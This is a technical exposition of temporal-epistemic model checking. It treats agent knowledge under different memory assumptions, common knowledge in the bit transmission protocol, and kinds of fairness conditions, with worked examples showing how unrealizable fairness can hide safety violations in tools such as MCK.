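The definition of K_i uses the agent's present local state, so the agent knows about the past only what that state records. Other definitions give it more to go on:

- Current observation: the agent cannot distinguish two situations if it observes the same thing in both.
- Observation plus clock: the observation and the time must both be the same. Huang and van der Meyden (2011), in *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking*, study this reading because many systems have clocks and use them, for example for timeouts.
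- Perfect recall: the agent's whole sequence of observations must be the same.

A simplified battery shows how they differ. It is sound, leaking or uncharged from the start, and the monitor sees only whether the charge is high or low:

| Battery | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | high | high | low |
| leaking | high | low | low |
| uncharged | low | low | low |

Suppose the battery leaks and the time is 1, so the monitor reads "low". If it uses only its current observation, it doesn't know that anything is wrong, because a sound battery also reads low later. With a clock, it knows the battery is not sound, since a sound one would still read high at time 1, but it cannot tell a leak from a missing charge. With perfect recall, it knows the battery leaks, because only a leaking battery reads high at time 0 and low at time 1.

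This last verdict assumes that the remembered sequence also shows how many steps have passed. If the monitor records only changes in the reading, a sound battery and a leaking one both give "high, then low", so it can rule out the uncharged battery but not the sound one. A monitor with a clock but no memory can rule out the sound battery but not the uncharged one.

The choice between current observation and perfect recall should depend on the requirement. For a φ without knowledge operators, anything an agent knows from its current observation it also knows with perfect recall. A requirement that an agent must know something is therefore safest to check against the current observation. Secrecy is safest to check against perfect recall, because if AG ¬K_i secret holds only for an agent without memory, an opponent who remembers past observations may still learn the secret. Halpern and Moses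 likewise prefer complete histories for impossibility proofs, because an agent that lacks the knowledge for an action even with its complete history can never have that knowledge.

Perfect recall takes more computation to check, and most model checkers evaluate knowledge from the agent's current local state. A designer can still give an agent some memory by adding variables to its local state, such as one that records whether the battery has ever read high.

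### Acknowledgements and common knowledge

Lomuscio and colleagues check two knowledge requirements for the bit transmission protocol:

- AG ((recack ∧ bit0) → K_Sender K_Receiver bit0)
- AG ((recack ∧ bit0) → C_{Sender,Receiver} bit0)

The first is true. A Sender with bit 0 and an acknowledgement can be in only one situation, and there the Receiver's local state is r0. The Receiver is in this state in two situations, before and after its acknowledgement gets through, and the bit is 0 in both.

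The second is false, and a chain of three steps shows why. It starts in the situation where everything has gone well:

```
bit 0, acknowledgement, Receiver r0
        │  the Receiver cannot distinguish these
bit 0, no acknowledgement, Receiver r0
        │  the Sender cannot distinguish these
bit 0, no acknowledgement, Receiver empty
        │  the Receiver cannot distinguish these
bit 1, no acknowledgement, Receiver empty
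```

The Receiver doesn't know whether its acknowledgement arrived. If it did not, the Sender doesn't know whether the bit arrived. If the bit did not arrive either, the Receiver doesn't know whether it is 0 or 1. The last situation has bit 1, so bit0 is not common knowledge in the first. Counting how often one can put "everyone knows" in front of bit0 shows where knowledge runs out:

| Situation with bit 0 | E bit0 | E E bit0 | E E E bit0 |
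|---|---|---|---|
| nothing has arrived | false | false | false |
| the bit has arrived | true | false | false |
| the acknowledgement has arrived | true | true | false |

Each successful delivery adds one level of nested knowledge. Acknowledging the acknowledgement would add another, but no finite number of messages adds every level. Giving the agents a clock or perfect recall doesn't help, because the same chain exists among runs of equal length in which the relevant messages get lost.

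Halpern and Moses prove this for all systems where messages may stop arriving at any time, and where an agent that hears nothing must consider it possible that none of its recent messages arrived. In such a system, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any communication. For example, if all agents can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

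This result matters for coordination requirements. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals on separate hills win if they attack together, and one who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture, and without any messages neither will attack. The safety requirement is AG (attack_A ↔ attack_B), which is plain CTL. General A's own history determines whether he attacks, so to meet the requirement, he must know when he attacks that B is attacking too. B must know the same about A, each must know that the other knows it, and so on, which makes the attack common knowledge. Messages that may be lost cannot create common knowledge, so the only protocols that meet the requirement are those in which nobody ever attacks. This is not apparent from the CTL formula, and a designer might spend a long time looking for a better exchange of messages.

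If agents must act at the same moment, the designer needs a more reliable channel or a weaker requirement. Halpern and Moses study weaker forms of coordination, such as acting within a fixed time of one another, which are possible in some practical systems that cannot attain strict common knowledge. The bit transmission protocol requires even less, since its Sender may stop as soon as K_Sender recbit holds.

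### Agents that know too much

Distribution and necessitation together imply that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. It is an obvious objection to K_i as an account of knowledge, because no person or program knows all these consequences. Under K_i, for example, anyone who knew the definition of a prime number would know, of every prime, that it is prime.

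K_i is usually read as a measure of the information in agent i's local state. Halpern and Moses state that their definition ascribes knowledge to a processor that need not be aware of it or compute anything to get it. For many designs this is enough, because the designer does the reasoning in advance. The Sender, for example, doesn't have to deduce that the bit has arrived. It follows a rule to stop when it has an acknowledgement, and the designer proves that the rule is sound. Bozzano and colleagues go further and generate a diagnoser automatically from its specification, so the component already contains the inferences from observations to faults when it starts to run.

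The reply fails when an agent has to work something out for itself. Consider an eavesdropper who holds a public key and a message encrypted with it by a method that uses no randomness. Only one original text fits, so the eavesdropper's local state determines it and K_i secret is true, but finding the text might take longer than anyone could wait. AG ¬K_i secret is therefore false for a system that may be secure in practice. This error is a safe one, because when the formula is true, no amount of computing will let the agent deduce the secret from its local state. The error is unsafe when the requirement is that an agent must know something, because K_M fault may be true while the monitor's program is too slow or too crude to detect the fault. Halpern and Moses accept that a definition of knowledge meant to match what processors can do has to take their computing power into account.

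A second failure occurs when an agent represents its surroundings wrongly. A train controller with a stuck sensor may record "tunnel empty" while a train is inside. By the truth principle, the controller doesn't know that the tunnel is empty, so CTLK classes the case as ignorance. But the controller will act as if the record were true, which is more dangerous than merely lacking the information. The requirement to check is the plain safety formula AG (record_empty → ¬occupied), in a model that includes the sensor's faults.

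Leaving those faults out of the model would hide the problem, because by necessitation every agent knows whatever is true throughout the model. If the modeller assumes that two faults never occur together, this becomes common knowledge among all agents. A monitor may then "know" that one component has failed only because the model excludes the other explanations. Fairness conditions are also assumptions and can give agents knowledge in the same way.

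## Fairness conditions that exclude runs avoiding a state forever

AF recack fails in the bit transmission protocol because the model includes paths on which the line never works, though nobody who uses such a line expects to see one. An interpreted system can leave the next step open only through a protocol that permits several actions. That choice of actions can represent noise in the environment, a scheduler deciding which of two programs runs on a processor, a coin flip, or a decision the designer hasn't made yet. A protocol lists the permitted actions but doesn't specify how often each occurs, so the model includes paths on which the same choice is made forever.

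Katoen gives an example with two threads, which are programs running side by side. One keeps adding 1 to x while x is at least 0. The other sets x to −1, once. The program stops as soon as the second thread runs, but the model contains a path on which the first thread takes every step. On real hardware, this would require one processor to be infinitely faster than the other.

Fairness conditions exclude runs that avoid a state forever. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) distinguishes two uses of these conditions. In a specification, a fairness condition requires the people who build the system to ensure that only fair runs occur. In a verification, it is an assumption, so the result is guaranteed only if the system behaves fairly.

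### Unconditional, strong and weak fairness

The definitions describe single paths, so they use the linear-time operators □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"), also written G and F in LTL. □◇Ψ means that Ψ holds infinitely often, and ◇□Φ means that Φ holds permanently from some point on. For a given action, let Φ mean that the action is possible now and Ψ that it has just happened.

- Unconditional fairness, □◇Ψ: the action happens infinitely often.
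- Strong fairness, □◇Φ → □◇Ψ: if the action is possible infinitely often, it happens infinitely often.
- Weak fairness, ◇□Φ → □◇Ψ: if the action is permanently possible from some point on, it happens infinitely often.

Every unconditionally fair path is strongly fair, and every strongly fair path is weakly fair. Older papers call unconditional fairness "impartiality", strong fairness "compassion" and weak fairness "justice".

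The two processes with a critical region (N_i for outside it, T_i for trying to enter, C_i for inside) show the difference, if a process may also stay where it is. The action in question is process 2 entering the critical region, which is possible when process 2 is trying and process 1 is not inside. Each path below repeats the stretch shown forever:

| Path | Unconditionally fair | Strongly fair | Weakly fair |
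|---|---|---|---|
| (a) the processes take turns in the critical region | yes | yes | yes |
| (b) N_1 N_2 → T_1 N_2 → C_1 N_2 → … | no | yes | yes |
| (c) N_1 T_2 → T_1 T_2 → C_1 T_2 → … | no | no | yes |
| (d) N_1 T_2 → N_1 T_2 → … | no | no | no |

On path (c), process 2 starves because process 1 always enters first, even though process 2 could enter infinitely often. Weak fairness doesn't exclude this path, because entry is impossible whenever process 1 is inside and so never stays possible permanently. On path (d), the region stays free and process 2 still doesn't enter, which even weak fairness forbids. Katoen's rule of thumb is to use strong fairness where processes compete for something and weak fairness where a scheduler might neglect one of them.

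On path (b), process 2 never requests entry. Most designers would accept this path, but unconditional fairness excludes it. If process 2 can switch itself off for good, unconditional fairness becomes useless, because no continuation after that is fair. Van Glabbeek and Höfner leave it out of their classification because they accept only realizable fairness, meaning that every finite run can continue as a fair one.

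A designer also has to decide which actions the fairness condition covers. A condition that is fair to each agent may still be unfair to some of that agent's actions, because an agent that gets infinitely many turns can use all of them for the same action.

### One set of states, or a pair

Weak fairness, ◇□Φ → □◇Ψ, can be written more simply as □◇(¬Φ ∨ Ψ), which means that infinitely often the action is either impossible or has just happened. The two formulas are equivalent because the implication fails only if the action is always possible from some point on but happens only finitely often. A fair path must therefore visit the set of states satisfying ¬Φ ∨ Ψ infinitely often. For process 2, this set contains every state in which process 2 is not waiting or process 1 is inside. Paths (a), (b) and (c) keep returning to this set, and path (d) never visits it.

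Strong fairness can't be expressed as a requirement to visit certain sets of states infinitely often. Suppose process 1 enters the critical region and stays there forever while process 2 waits, so the path keeps repeating the single state C_1 T_2. This path is strongly fair to process 2, because process 2 is never able to enter. Each of the required sets would therefore have to contain C_1 T_2. But path (c) also visits C_1 T_2 infinitely often, so it would wrongly count as fair. Strong fairness instead needs a pair of sets for each action, one for Φ and one for Ψ. For each pair, a fair path either visits the first set only finitely often or visits the second infinitely often.

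The same path shows that strong fairness for entering is not enough to prevent starvation. Process 1 must also leave the region eventually. Weak fairness for leaving ensures this, because process 1 can always leave while it is inside.

The difference between weak and strong fairness matters when choosing a tool. The model checker MCMAS of Lomuscio and colleagues accepts a list of Boolean conditions, each of which must be true infinitely often. A designer can write weak fairness in this form, but not strong fairness without changing the model. Because the conditions are about states, a state must also show which action has just happened. In the bit transmission protocol, the environment's record of its last action serves only this purpose.

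### A and E over fair paths

In LTL, a fairness assumption can be part of the formula. To check φ on all fair paths, one checks "fair → φ" on all paths. Katoen explains that this doesn't work in CTL because it would require formulas of the form A(fair → φ) and E(fair ∧ φ), which combine several temporal statements under one path quantifier and so belong to CTL*, not CTL.

Nor can one get around this with a cleverer formula. CTL can express that every path visits p infinitely often, which is AG AF p. But Emerson and Halpern proved, in their paper on branching and linear time, that no CTL formula means "some path visits p infinitely often". The two obvious attempts fail in opposite directions:

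- EG EF p is too weak. Suppose "work" can repeat or lead to "reset", and after a reset the system switches off for good. The path that repeats "work" forever makes EG EF reset true, since a reset is always possible along it. But no path resets more than once.
- EG AF p is too strong. Suppose instead that the system returns to work after each reset. One path alternates between the two states and resets infinitely often. But AF reset is false at "work", because "work" may repeat forever, so EG AF reset is false there too.

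The usual solution, which goes back to Emerson and Lei (1986), keeps the formulas and changes their meaning. The designer states the fairness conditions separately, so that A means "on all fair paths" and E means "on some fair path". These conditions apply to the whole formula. *Monadic second order logic as the model companion of temporal logic* (Ghilardi and van Gool, 2016) instead gives EG a second argument. EG(φ, ψ) means that some path satisfies φ at every position and ψ infinitely often, so each part of a formula can have its own fairness condition.

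Fairness depends only on what happens infinitely often along a path, so adding or removing a finite beginning does not change whether the path is fair. EF φ is therefore true if a finite path leads to a state where φ holds and from which some fair path starts. If a fair path starts from every reachable state, fairness makes no difference to EF p or EX p for an atomic proposition p. But it does affect EG p, because the infinite path that keeps p true must itself be fair, and therefore also AF p, which is equivalent to ¬EG ¬p.

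Katoen's example is an arbiter that flips a coin to decide which of two processes may enter its critical region. Without a fairness condition, AG AF crit_1 is false because the coin may show the wrong side forever. If heads and tails must each come up infinitely often, AG AF crit_1 and AG AF crit_2 are both true.

### The bit transmission protocol on a line that works

Lomuscio and colleagues require the environment to perform sendSR infinitely often, where sendSR delivers messages in both directions. Under this condition AF recack is true. The Sender sends its bit in every round until it receives an acknowledgement, so the bit arrives no later than the first round with sendSR. The Receiver sends acknowledgements from the next round on, and one gets through because sendSR happens again.

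The designer doesn't need to choose between weak and strong fairness here. The environment's protocol permits all four actions in every state, so sendSR is always possible, and all three kinds of fairness impose the same requirement on that action.

The condition is stronger than necessary, however. It excludes a line that alternates between sendS and sendR and never delivers both ways in the same round, even though the protocol works over such a line. It is enough for the line to deliver from each agent infinitely often, with sendSR counting for both. Some delivery from the Sender then brings the bit, and some later delivery from the Receiver brings an acknowledgement. One delivery in each direction would not be enough, because the Receiver's might come first, when it has nothing to send.

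| What happens infinitely often | AF recbit | AF recack |
|---|---|---|
| no condition | false | false |
| deliveries from the Receiver | false | false |
| deliveries from the Sender | true | false |
| deliveries from the Sender, and deliveries from the Receiver | true | true |
| deliveries both ways in one round | true | true |

The false entries in the second and third rows come from the paths on which the environment always performs sendR or always performs sendS. The fourth row gives a better theorem than the fifth because it has the same conclusion under a weaker assumption, and so covers more lines.

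These results depend on the Sender not skipping rounds. If it sent only in every second round, for example to save power, the line could work in exactly the other rounds forever. This run would satisfy every condition in the table, but the bit would never arrive. Excluding it requires the condition that if the Sender sends infinitely often, the line delivers one of its messages infinitely often. This condition has the form of strong fairness, so it needs the pair of sets.

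### From possible to inevitable

Instead of choosing conditions one by one, a designer can require strong fairness for every transition in the graph. A path that visits a state infinitely often must then take every transition out of that state infinitely often. In a finite model, if p always remains reachable under the ordinary semantics (AG EF p), then p holds infinitely often on every fair path (AG AF p).

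The proof by van Glabbeek and Höfner uses the distance of a state from p, meaning the length of the shortest path from it to a state where p holds. If AG EF p is true, every reachable state has a finite distance. Because the model is finite, any fair path visits at least one state infinitely often. Among the states it visits infinitely often, let s be one with the smallest distance, n. If n were greater than 0, s would have an arrow to a state at distance n − 1. Because the path is fair, it would take this arrow infinitely often and therefore visit the nearer state infinitely often, which contradicts the choice of s. So n is 0, and p holds infinitely often along the path.

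The converse also holds. Every finite path extends to a fair one, so if every fair path from a state reaches p, at least one path does. No realizable fairness condition can achieve more, because if p is unreachable from a state, no fair path from that state reaches it.

In the system where "work" can repeat or lead to "reset", this assumption excludes the path that repeats "work" forever, so AG AF reset becomes true. AG AF recack also becomes true in the bit transmission protocol, and the directions of delivery need not be considered. However, the assumption also removes the difference between AG EF and AG AF. For an emergency stop, it excludes the path on which nobody ever needs the stop.

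The assumption also applies to unwelcome transitions. In the bit transmission protocol, it requires the environment to perform sendNone infinitely often, so it excludes runs in which the line works perfectly from some point on. If a crash is possible from every reachable state, the assumption makes a crash inevitable.

The proof requires a finite number of states. In the program that keeps adding 1 to x, each value of x gives a new state. On the path where the other thread never acts, no state occurs twice, so no single transition is possible more than once. This makes the path strongly fair, so strong fairness does not guarantee that the program stops.

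### Fairness and probability one

Strong fairness of every transition is closely related to probability. Suppose each transition out of a state has a fixed positive probability, and the probabilities at each state add up to 1. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that a path reaches a set of good states with probability 1, whatever the values of these probabilities, exactly when every path that is strongly fair to all transitions reaches it.

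In a finite model where AG EF p is true, the system reaches p with probability one. This is because there are N and ε > 0 such that, from every reachable state, the system reaches p within N steps with probability at least ε. The chance of missing p for kN steps is therefore at most (1 − ε)^k, which approaches 0 as k grows. The exact probabilities affect only how long the system takes to reach p.

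This gives fairness a reasonable justification when a choice represents random noise. The path on which the line fails forever is still in the model, but its probability is zero. The justification requires that the line's chance of working does not fade away over time. Suppose a line wears out, so that it works in round n with probability 1/(n+1)². Delivery is then possible in every round, but the probability that the line never works is ¾ · 8/9 · 15/16 · … = ½.

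### The case against assuming fairness

Choices in a model of several agents often represent another agent's decision, and that agent may never choose a particular option. Van Glabbeek and Höfner give the example of Bob, who keeps calling Alice. Whenever he calls, she can answer or do something else. All the usual fairness assumptions imply that they eventually talk, even though Alice may have broken up with Bob and may never intend to answer. Van Glabbeek and Höfner conclude that fairness assumptions are unwarranted by default, because they amount to the belief that whoever tries often enough will succeed, and there is "nothing in our understanding of the physical universe that supports such a belief".

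They propose relying on weaker assumptions where possible. The weakest is progress, the assumption that a system does not stop while it can still take a step. CTL has this built in, because every state has a successor and the quantifiers range over infinite paths. In an interpreted system, progress guarantees little, because a step in which every agent does nothing also counts.

Justness is slightly stronger. Suppose Cataline is about to eat a croissant in Paris while Alice makes an endless series of phone calls in London. In an interleaved model, where one action happens at a time, one path consists only of phone calls. The system makes progress on this path, but Cataline never eats, although nothing prevents her. Justness excludes the path by requiring that once a transition is possible, at least one of the components it needs eventually takes part in some transition. Eating the croissant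 needs only Cataline, and it is the only thing she can do, so she eats.

A third example, from *Justness* (van Glabbeek, 2019), shows a limit of justness. Bart stands at a crowded bar without a queue, and the barman can always serve someone else. Bart's order needs the barman, who takes part in a transition each time he serves another customer. Justness therefore allows Bart to wait forever, as he might in a real bar, whereas weak fairness guarantees him a beer.

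| Does it have to happen? | Progress | Justness | Weak fairness | Strong fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataline eats her croissant | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bart gets a beer | no | no | yes | yes |
| a waiting process enters a contested critical region | no | no | no | yes |

Another defect of weak fairness is that what it guarantees can depend on how finely one describes the system. If Alice's other activity is a single action, Bob's call is possible in every state, and weak fairness guarantees that she answers. If the same activity is described as two actions, looking up a number and calling it, she can't answer Bob between them. His call is then no longer possible in every state, so weak fairness no longer guarantees that she answers, even though nothing about Alice has changed.

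### What can be said in defence

Van Glabbeek and Höfner themselves make an exception for the alternating bit protocol, a relative of the bit transmission protocol that relays a whole stream of messages. Both protocols resend messages over an unreliable line. Without a fairness assumption, no such protocol is correct, and a designer would lose the chance to find mistakes in its logic that are unrelated to a line that never delivers anything. The same reasoning supports the assumption about the line in the bit transmission protocol.

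Another defence is that the designer may be able to make a fairness condition hold. If the choice represents a scheduler, the designer can build a fair one, though strong fairness can require much more memory than weak fairness. Van Glabbeek and Höfner discuss a clerk who serves customers at n windows, where some customers go home and come back. They cite Fischer and Paterson (1983), who showed that a strongly fair way of choosing the next window needs at least n! states of memory, while weak fairness needs only n. With ten windows, strong fairness therefore needs at least 3,628,800 states, compared with ten for weak fairness.

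In this example, neither weak nor strong fairness is quite what the office manager wants. Weak fairness lets the clerk serve window 1 forever, because she can't serve another window while she is busy. Strong fairness rules out even serving the windows in order. A customer at window 3 might always arrive just after the clerk starts serving window 1 and leave just before she finishes at window 2. She is free for a moment between the two, so she could serve him infinitely often, but it is always window 2's turn. Van Glabbeek and Höfner define an intermediate notion, which requires that a request eventually be served if it stands permanently and can be served infinitely often. Serving the windows in order satisfies this condition, because it doesn't require the clerk to serve a customer who keeps leaving.

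One can also use a doubtful fairness assumption and interpret the result accordingly. According to Katoen, an assumption that is too strong excludes realistic paths, so any error the model checker finds is real, but a pass proves little. If the assumption is too weak, a pass is reliable, but an error may rest on a path that would never occur. It therefore makes sense to check a liveness requirement without fairness first, then add only the condition that excludes the path refuting it.

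The dispute over fairness is older than justness. Jayadev Misra wrote a rebuttal of Edsger Dijkstra's position in 1988. Much of the dispute is about what a choice in the model represents. Fairness is a good approximation for steady random noise, and for a scheduler it is a requirement that someone can implement. Neither justification applies to the decisions of an independent agent, and even less to those of an opponent. A model of several agents usually contains all of these, so a designer should justify each fairness condition separately. Strong fairness of every transition makes that impossible because it applies the same assumption to Alice's decisions as to noise on a communication line.

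### No deadline

Even a justified fairness condition doesn't limit how long anything takes. A line that first works after a million years can satisfy □◇Ψ, just as one that works in every second round does. For the same reason, no finite record of the line's behaviour can show that it is unfair. AF recack under fairness therefore means only that the acknowledgement eventually arrives, and a designer who needs it within a minute would have to prove that separately.

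Bounded fairness replaces "infinitely often" with a numerical bound. For example, one can assume that the line works in both directions at least once in any k consecutive rounds. The bit then arrives within k rounds and the acknowledgement within 2k. Any violation shows up as k failed rounds in a row, so the assumption is a safety property and a monitor can detect when it fails. To build the assumption into the model, the designer adds a counter of failed rounds to the environment's local state and changes the protocol to permit only sendSR once the counter reaches k − 1. The model then has more states, but AF recack is true in ordinary CTL, with no special meaning for A and E.

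Finitary fairness, which Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger introduced in the 1990s, requires each path to have some bound k on the waits, but doesn't fix k in advance. It excludes a line whose failures last 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds, which ordinary fairness allows even though the waits grow without limit. It gives designers no specific deadline, but it suits schedulers because a fair scheduler with finite memory can't let the waits grow forever.

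Neither version suits random noise. If a line works at random in half of all rounds, it will, with probability one, eventually fail any given number of times in a row. It therefore almost certainly satisfies ordinary fairness but violates both of these conditions. A deadline for a noisy line has to be calculated from the probabilities. If each round either delivers both ways or delivers nothing, with equal chances, the probability that the bit has still not arrived after 20 rounds is slightly less than one in a million.

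## What fairness does to safety checks and to knowledge

Designers usually add a fairness condition to make a liveness requirement such as AF recack hold. But the condition applies to the whole model, so it also changes the meaning of AG and K_i. At worst, a safety check passes even though the real system can reach an accident, and K_i holds for facts that agent i doesn't know.

### Knowledge over fair reachable states

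Huang and van der Meyden, in *Model Checking Games for a Fair Branching-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic*, define the meaning of CTLK formulas in a model whose fairness conditions are sets of states to be visited infinitely often. A run is a fair path that starts in an initial state, and a point is a moment on a run. The definitions then use only runs:

- EX φ holds at a point if some run with the same states up to now satisfies φ at the next moment. The other path quantifiers also range over runs that share the present history.
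- K_i φ holds at a point if φ holds at every point of every run where agent i has the same local state.
- The system satisfies φ if φ holds at the start of every run.

A state occurs on some run exactly when it is both reachable and fair. If it is reachable, a finite path leads to it from an initial state. If it is fair, a fair path starts there. Joining the two paths gives a run, because a finite beginning has no effect on fairness. For states, the definition of knowledge therefore becomes:

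K_i φ holds at s if φ holds at every fair reachable state t with s ∼_i t.

*Reasoning about Strategies under Partial Observability and Fairness Constraints* (Busard, Pecheur and colleagues, 2013) uses the same clause. *Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking* (2012) justifies the usual restriction of K_i to reachable states on the grounds that the agent knows how the whole system behaves. Restricting K_i further, to fair states, means every agent also knows that the fairness conditions hold.

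### Which results can change

A fairness condition removes paths, so a false A-formula ("on all paths") can become true, and a true E-formula ("on some path") can become false. K_i behaves like A, because it requires φ in all the states agent i considers possible, and fairness can only reduce their number.

So a formula that is true without fairness stays true under any fairness condition if it negates only atomic propositions and otherwise uses only ∧, ∨, A-operators and knowledge operators. AG (recack → K_Sender recbit) is an example, since the implication is short for ¬recack ∨ K_Sender recbit.

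The rule does not cover the secrecy requirement AG ¬K_i secret, which negates a knowledge operator. Fairness leaves fewer states to check, but it may also let the agent know the secret.

The rule also doesn't cover recoverability, AG EF reset, which a fairness assumption can change from false to true or from true to false. Suppose "work" can repeat, lead to a reset and back, or lead to a dead end. AG EF reset is false because of the dead end. If the designer assumes that resets happen infinitely often, no fair path enters the dead end and the formula becomes true, although the real system can still get stuck. Suppose instead that "work" can repeat or lead to a reset state that the system never leaves. AG EF reset is true, but it becomes false if the designer assumes that "work" recurs infinitely often, because then no fair path contains a reset.

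### An accident that disappears from the check

Suppose a controller has ordered a pump to stop. In the initial state s0 the pump is still running. At the next step it either stops (s1) or jams, so that the tank overflows (t). Let p mean that the tank is not overflowing:

```
           ┌──→ s1 (p)       stays here forever
 s0 (p) ───┤
           └──→ t  (not p)   stays here forever
```

The controller, agent i, gets no reading from the pump. Its local state records only that one step has passed since the order, so the controller cannot distinguish s1 from t. The designer wants to assume that the pump eventually responds, so they write the fairness condition {s1}.

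Without this condition there are two paths from s0, and the one through t refutes AG p. At s1 the controller must consider t possible, so K_i p is false. With the condition, the path through t is unfair because it never visits s1. The only run left is s0, s1, s1, and so on:

| Formula | No fairness condition | Fairness condition {s1} |
|---|---|---|
| AF stopped, at s0 | false | true |
| AG p, at s0 | false | true |
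| EF ¬p, at s0 | true | false |
| K_i p, at s1 | false | true |

The designer wanted to change only the first row. The real pump can still jam in a single step, and the model still contains that step. The condition excludes the path because the pump never stops after the accident, but a later stop would not undo the overflow.

The clause for K_i also makes K_i p true at t, where p is false, because s1 is the only fair reachable state that matches the controller's local state. The truth principle, K_i φ → φ, is therefore guaranteed only at fair reachable states. Huang and van der Meyden's definition avoids the contradiction because no run passes through t, so it never evaluates a formula there. A real controller could still end up in that situation and act on its supposed knowledge of p.

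Suppose the designer adds an arrow from t to s1 to represent a mechanic who can free the pump. By keeping the fairness condition {s1}, the designer then assumes that the mechanic eventually succeeds. A fair path now starts at t, so AG p is false again, and so is K_i p at s1. AF stopped remains true.

If no mechanic exists, the designer can use weak fairness instead, which requires the pump to stop only if stopping remains possible. As a set of states, this condition is {s1, t}, because a jammed pump cannot stop. The path through t is now fair, and both AG p and AF stopped are false, as they should be. In general, weak or strong fairness for a finite number of actions never removes a reachable state, because from any state one can build a fair path by always taking the currently possible action that has waited longest.

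### Why realizable fairness is safe

Fairness conditions are realizable if every reachable state has a fair path starting from it. The condition {s1} is not realizable in the original pump model, because no fair path starts at t. Katoen states that under realizable fairness, a safety property holds exactly when it holds without fairness, but that this equivalence may not hold when the fairness is not realizable.

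Realizable fairness conditions do not change whether AG p holds when p is a plain fact about the state. If AG p fails without fairness, a finite path leads from an initial state to a state s where p is false. Since the conditions are realizable, a fair path starts at s. The two paths together form a fair path that violates AG p. Conversely, if a fair path violates AG p, then AG p also fails without fairness.

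For K_i p, realizability means that the fair reachable states are all the reachable states, so K_i ranges over the same states as it does without fairness. Whether p is true in each state doesn't depend on any path.

The result extends to many nested formulas. Realizable fairness leaves E[… U …] unchanged, as it does EX and EF. This follows from the rules for these operators in *Fairness in CTL* (Katoen, 2009). Any formula built from plain facts, Boolean connectives, knowledge operators, EX and E[… U …] therefore keeps its truth value at every reachable state. This includes formulas with AX, AG and EF. The proof also works for agents with a clock or perfect recall, because they distinguish situations by finite histories, and every finite history is the beginning of some run.

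The *MCK 1.1.0 User Manual* (2014), for a model checker for knowledge and time, gives the example of a robot that moves along a corridor and has to stop in a goal region, positions 2 to 4. Its sensor may be wrong by one, so it halts as soon as the reading is at least 3. The specification requires that the reading is at least 3 exactly when the robot knows it is in the goal region. The model includes a fairness condition that rules out runs in which the environment holds the robot in place forever. This condition is realizable, since the environment can always move the robot on until it halts. The specification therefore has the same truth value with or without the condition. Only a requirement such as "the robot eventually halts" needs it.

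Realizable fairness can still change the truth of EG, AF and A[… U …] formulas, and therefore what an agent knows about the future. In the bit transmission protocol, the condition that the line delivers messages in both directions infinitely often is realizable. Before the acknowledgement arrives, the Sender doesn't know whether the Receiver has the bit, with or without this condition. But adding the condition changes K_Sender AF recbit from false to true. The Sender then knows that the Receiver will eventually have the bit, because the modeller has assumed that the line keeps delivering.

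### Conditions that no path can meet

If no fair path starts in any initial state, every claim about all paths holds vacuously, including AG false.

Busard and colleagues describe a card game with three cards, in which A beats K, K beats Q, and Q beats A. The dealer gives the player one card, keeps one and leaves one on the table. The player may swap his card for the one on the table, and if he doesn't win, the dealer deals again. If the player always keeps his card, AF win is false, because the dealer may give him a losing card every time. To represent a dealer who deals at random, Busard and colleagues add a fairness condition for each possible deal, requiring that deal to occur infinitely often.

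If the dealer also deals again after a win, AF win becomes true because every fair path reaches a win. If a win instead ends the game and the model stays in a final state forever, the winning deals cannot occur infinitely often, as the fairness conditions require. No path is then fair, so AF win and AG ¬win are both vacuously true.

The usual test for vacuity, checking EF request alongside AG (request → AF response), gives different results depending on how a tool treats initial states. Katoen requires a formula to hold at every initial state. If there are no fair paths, EF request is false and AG ¬request is true, which wrongly suggests that the protocols make requests impossible. Huang and van der Meyden require a formula to hold at the start of every run. If there are no runs, every formula passes, including EF request. AG false is a more reliable test because, under both definitions,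 it holds exactly when no initial state is fair.

### Checks to run first

AG false detects only the extreme case. It fails in the pump model, where one run survives, so it gives no warning about the accident. The designer needs to know whether every reachable state starts a fair path. If the fairness conditions are sets Q_1, …, Q_k, ordinary CTL can answer this. The conditions are realizable exactly when each of these formulas holds without fairness:

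AG EF Q_1, …, AG EF Q_k

If a fair path starts at every reachable state, each set is reachable from every such state. Conversely, if every formula holds, a path can go from any reachable state to Q_1, then to Q_2, and so on through the list, and then start again. This path visits every set infinitely often.

The designer must switch fairness off for this check. With fairness on, the formulas are always true, because every state on a fair path is followed by a visit to each Q_j. AG EG true is also always true with fairness on, because EG true then holds exactly at the fair states and AG ranges over only those states.

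In the pump model, AG EF s1 fails, and the path from s0 to t that refutes it is the accident. In the card game that ends with a win, the check fails at the final state. The condition on the line in the bit transmission protocol passes.

It also makes sense to check safety requirements without fairness conditions. If AG p holds without them, it holds under every fairness condition. If it holds only with them, the system can reach a state that violates p, but the fairness conditions exclude every path that reaches it.

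If a fairness condition is unrealizable, we also can't justify ignoring unfair paths on the grounds that they have probability zero. Some finite path then leads to an unfair state, and that path has positive probability if every transition does. If a pump jams once in a hundred times, the condition {s1} discards the one run in a hundred in which the tank overflows. The *MCK 1.1.0 User Manual* forbids combining fairness statements with probabilistic specifications because the combination is problematic when unfair transitions have non-zero probability.

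### How MCK exposes unfair states

MCK ignores unfair states when it decides whether a formula holds, but its manual warns that an unfair reachable state is "typically a bug". The tool has a debugging game that can show the user where such states come from. Huang and van der Meyden could have removed these states before the game without changing any result, but they kept them so that the user could diagnose the error.

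The user and the system play the game on a formula. One player claims that the formula is true, the other claims that it is false, and each move leads to a smaller formula or another state. If a specification has failed, the system has a winning strategy when the user claims that it is true, and the user can learn from losing which states are responsible.

To refute K_i φ, a player must name a state where φ is false and that agent i cannot distinguish from the current one. The opponent may reply that φ is true there, that the state is unreachable, or that it is unfair. To defend a state as fair, a player must construct a path from it that ends in a loop meeting every fairness condition. To defend it as reachable, the player must trace a path back to an initial state.

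For the pump with condition {s1}, AG p holds, so MCK offers no game on it. The manual recommends exploring a formula that holds by checking its negation, here EF ¬p. This check fails, and MCK prompts the user to choose whether to include unfair states in the game. If the user includes them, they can move from s0 to t, where the tank is overflowing. MCK then reports that t is unfair. The user has to build a loop through s1 but cannot, because the only arrow from t leads back to t.

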